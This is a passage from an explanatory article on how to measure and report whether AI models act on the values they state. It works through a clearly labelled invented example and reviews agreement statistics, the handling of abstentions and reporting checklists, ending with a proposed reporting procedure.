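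A claim that one model is more consistent than another can hold even when the models' scores change. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models the same two-option scenarios about cultural values. The scores shifted by more than 20 percent of the scale when the topic, role, language or sampling settings changed, but the models' rank order stayed largely the same. These scores measured which values the models favored, so nobody knows whether consistency rankings are equally stable. Comparisons between models also depend on the statistic. Guerdan and colleagues prove that if one measure of agreement isn't an increasing function of another, then on some data the two will rank a pair of AI judges in opposite orders.

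### An invented model with 16 values

Suppose a researcher sets each of 16 values against a user's instructions in 50 conflicts, and poses every conflict both as an abstract question and as a dilemma. The model abstains 60 percent of the time in each format and otherwise nearly always sides with the value.

| | Dilemma: for the value | Dilemma: against | Dilemma: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question: for the value | 210 | 20 | 74 |
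| Question: against | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Question: abstains | 62 | 18 | 400 |

For the ranking, assume the model gives 20 decisive answers about each value in each format. The next table groups the 16 values by how often the model sided against them in the questions.

| Answers against the value in questions | Number of values | Answers against each of those values in dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 7 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
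| 1 of 20 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| 2 of 20 | 3 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 3 of 20 | 2 | 2, 4 |

The same 1,600 answers then give these results:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| It acts as it says | 216 of 240 decisive pairs match (90%), at 30% coverage |
| It ranks values in the same order | ρ = 0.12 |
| Its statements predict its actions | It sides with the value in 91% of decisive choices after endorsing it, 78% after abstaining and 40% after rejecting it |
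| It is undecided in the same places | κ = 0.58 for whether it abstains |
| Its errors run in one direction | In 20 of 24 mismatches, it endorsed the value and then acted against it |

One paper could report that this model does what it says 90 percent of the time, and another that its stated and revealed priorities are almost uncorrelated. Both calculations would be correct. Agreement is high because the model sides with nearly every value in both formats. The correlation does not reflect that shared tendency and depends on which values got one or two more answers against them than the others.

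Neither number is strong evidence on its own. So few answers went against the values that agreement could not have fallen below 204 of 240, or 85 percent, even if no item had two such answers. Menzner and Leidner recommend reporting this minimum because a high score can look impressive when a low one was impossible. κ, which adjusts for how common the dominant answer is, is only 0.29.

The correlation is even weaker evidence. If the answers are independent, chance accounts for nearly four-fifths of the variation between values in each format. The noise ceiling is therefore about 0.2, which is the highest correlation expected even from a model with exactly the same underlying priorities in both formats. For values in general, the 95 percent interval around 0.12 runs from about −0.35 to 0.55. The test can't measure the order, so the researcher should not conclude that the order changed.

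The model's statements do seem to carry some information about its actions, since it is less likely to side with a value it has rejected. But the 40 percent comes from only ten items. Predicting that the model will always side with the value would be right on 214 of the 240 decisive pairs, just two fewer than predicting from its statements. A high match rate alone also doesn't show self-knowledge. If another model endorsed the value in all 240 questions, its statements would match this model's actions 89 percent of the time.

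The model sided with the value in 96 percent of the questions in these pairs and 89 percent of the dilemmas, so on balance it overstated its support. However, it went against its rejections at a higher rate (4 of 10) than its endorsements (9 percent). Most of the mismatches involve endorsements partly because the model endorsed the value far more often than it rejected it.

Treating abstention as a third category lowers agreement from 90 to 77 percent but raises κ from 0.29 to 0.55. The rise comes from the 400 conflicts on which the model abstained twice, so the higher κ supports the claim that the model is undecided on the same conflicts both times, but not the claim that its choices follow its statements. Counting every pair with an abstention as a disagreement lowers agreement to 27 percent. If the model had an unstated choice each time it abstained, agreement could be anywhere from 27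 to 97 percent.

Counting abstentions as half-wins wouldn't change the rank correlation here, because the model abstains equally often on every value.

### What existing guidelines require

Since 2011, medical researchers have had a checklist for agreement studies, the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS). *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* (Oster, Carney and colleagues, 2013) reproduces its 15 items. Researchers who follow the checklist report how many raters and subjects they included, whether the ratings were independent, and how uncertain the estimates are. No item mentions missing or indeterminate answers.

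Oster and colleagues applied the GRRAS checklist to a set of breast biopsies and suggested two additions, one on the study population and one on the reference diagnosis. Their form let expert pathologists mark a case as borderline between two diagnoses, but neither addition covers how to score such cases. *Inter‐Rater Reliability in Pre‐Anaesthetic Airway Assessment*, a newer protocol for a systematic review, addresses this gap. It adapts GRRAS to judge the quality of studies, and its criteria include the handling of missing or indeterminate data.

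More than 200 journals have adopted STARD, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy that was first published in 2003. Its developers expanded it to 30 items in 2015, as Korevaar, Cohen and colleagues (2016) describe in *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy*. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, one of these items covers how researchers handled missing test data.

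A checklist item doesn't guarantee that anyone follows it, though. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 studies published in *European Radiology* in 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20 percent explained how they had handled indeterminate results, and fewer than 20 percent published a table of the test results against the reference standard, the two things a reader needs most to recalculate a score.

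Guidelines for AI evaluations pay less attention to non-answers, partly because most of them concern what models can do and not what models value:

- The summary checklist in McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the scoring method, uncertainty and results under alternative conditions. It also asks which safety measures were active, which could affect refusals, but has no item on how to count them.
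- *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten members including the United States and the European Union, asks evaluators to keep full logs and document how they combine scores. It treats refusals mainly as an obstacle to measuring capability, and suggests adjusting prompts to reduce them. Tests of how a model tends to behave are outside its scope.
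- Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a reporting framework from a review of 52 papers. Its item groups include scoring, transparency and reproducibility, but none is specifically about non-answers.

The advice to reduce refusals makes sense if a refusal hides an ability. But in a consistency evaluation, changing the prompt until the model picks a side changes what the evaluation measures.

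Basic reporting is also often incomplete. Reuel and colleagues applied their framework to more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed for reproduction. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute NIST about its draft guidance, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

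Individual evaluations set their own rules for counting abstentions and failed replies. *JMed48k* (2026), a test based on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unreadable replies and software errors as wrong answers. This is reasonable for an exam, but a question about privacy and care has no wrong answer. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), which tests whether models abstain when none of the options is valid, counts abstentions separately from failed or unreadable replies. This would suit consistency evaluations too.

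### A short reporting procedure

These steps would let readers check most of the claims in the first table.

1. *Publish the full table of answers.* Include a row and a column for each kind of non-answer, and list unreadable replies and unasked questions separately. For rankings, publish the counts for each value. Check the coding of non-answers as well. *MARO* (2026), an evaluation of question answering over Korean policy reports, used keywords and reply length to separate clean refusals from hedged answers. On 80 ratings of unanswerable questions, its rule for refusals agreed with human reviewers 67 times.

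2. *Fix the claim, the statistic and the treatment of abstentions in advance.* Researchers who describe their *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* advise settling whether a study concerns agreement or reliability before it begins, because the choice affects which data to collect. Menzner and Leidner warn against choosing a coefficient after seeing which one gives the most favorable result. *Strangers to Themselves* fixed its main claims before scoring its test data, and three outcomes then failed to replicate as specified. Without that commitment, readers might never have learned about them.

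3. *Report coverage next to the score.* Give it for each value and each model when the claim is about a ranking or a comparison. *MARO* publishes one average for answerable questions and another that includes unanswerable ones, and warns that the two are not interchangeable.

4. *Give an interval from resampled questions.* Leave the abstentions in when resampling, and recalculate the coverage as well as the score each time. If the budget allows more data, write new questions before repeating old ones. In an analysis by Žatuchin that Didenko and colleagues cite, going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

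5. *Show at least one alternative treatment of abstentions.* Choose one that could weaken the conclusion. For the invented model, 90 percent after deletion and 27 percent with no credit would warn readers that the result depends on what the abstentions mean.

Researchers can fix the analysis in advance and still explore the data afterward. For example, they may discover only from the answers that a model uses "it depends" to mean "equal". They can then report a new analysis beside the planned one and label it as new.

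### One headline number or several

The best argument for a single statistic chosen in advance is that it prevents researchers from picking whichever measure makes a model look consistent. With seven claims, several coefficients and half a dozen treatments of abstention, almost any model can look consistent by some measure. A single statistic also makes it possible to follow a model over time or compare dozens of models, which is hard to do from dozens of large tables. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts summary statistics for headline comparisons but calls them insufficient on their own.

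The argument against combining these claims into a single score is that people use these evaluations for different decisions. A developer who wants to rely on a model's promises needs to know how often it breaks them. Someone who wants to predict its choices between competing values needs to know how it ranks them. In a combined score, the weights determine which failures count most, and few readers will examine the weights.

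Multiplying agreement by coverage penalizes abstention, but it can give the same score to models that contradict themselves at very different rates. The invented model would score 27 percent while contradicting itself on 3 percent of all the conflicts. A model that never abstained and acted as it said on only 27 percent of the conflicts would get the same score while contradicting itself on 73 percent. STONIC's overall index also combined consistency with coverage. Didenko and colleagues report that its makers called the index exploratory and that no model configuration met their coverage threshold for a confirmed result.

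A headline statistic is most useful when it supports one specific claim and the researcher chose it before seeing the data. The sentence that reports it should also give its coverage, the share of cases it is based on. For example, "90 percent agreement on the 30 percent of conflicts where the model chose both times" is short enough for an abstract.
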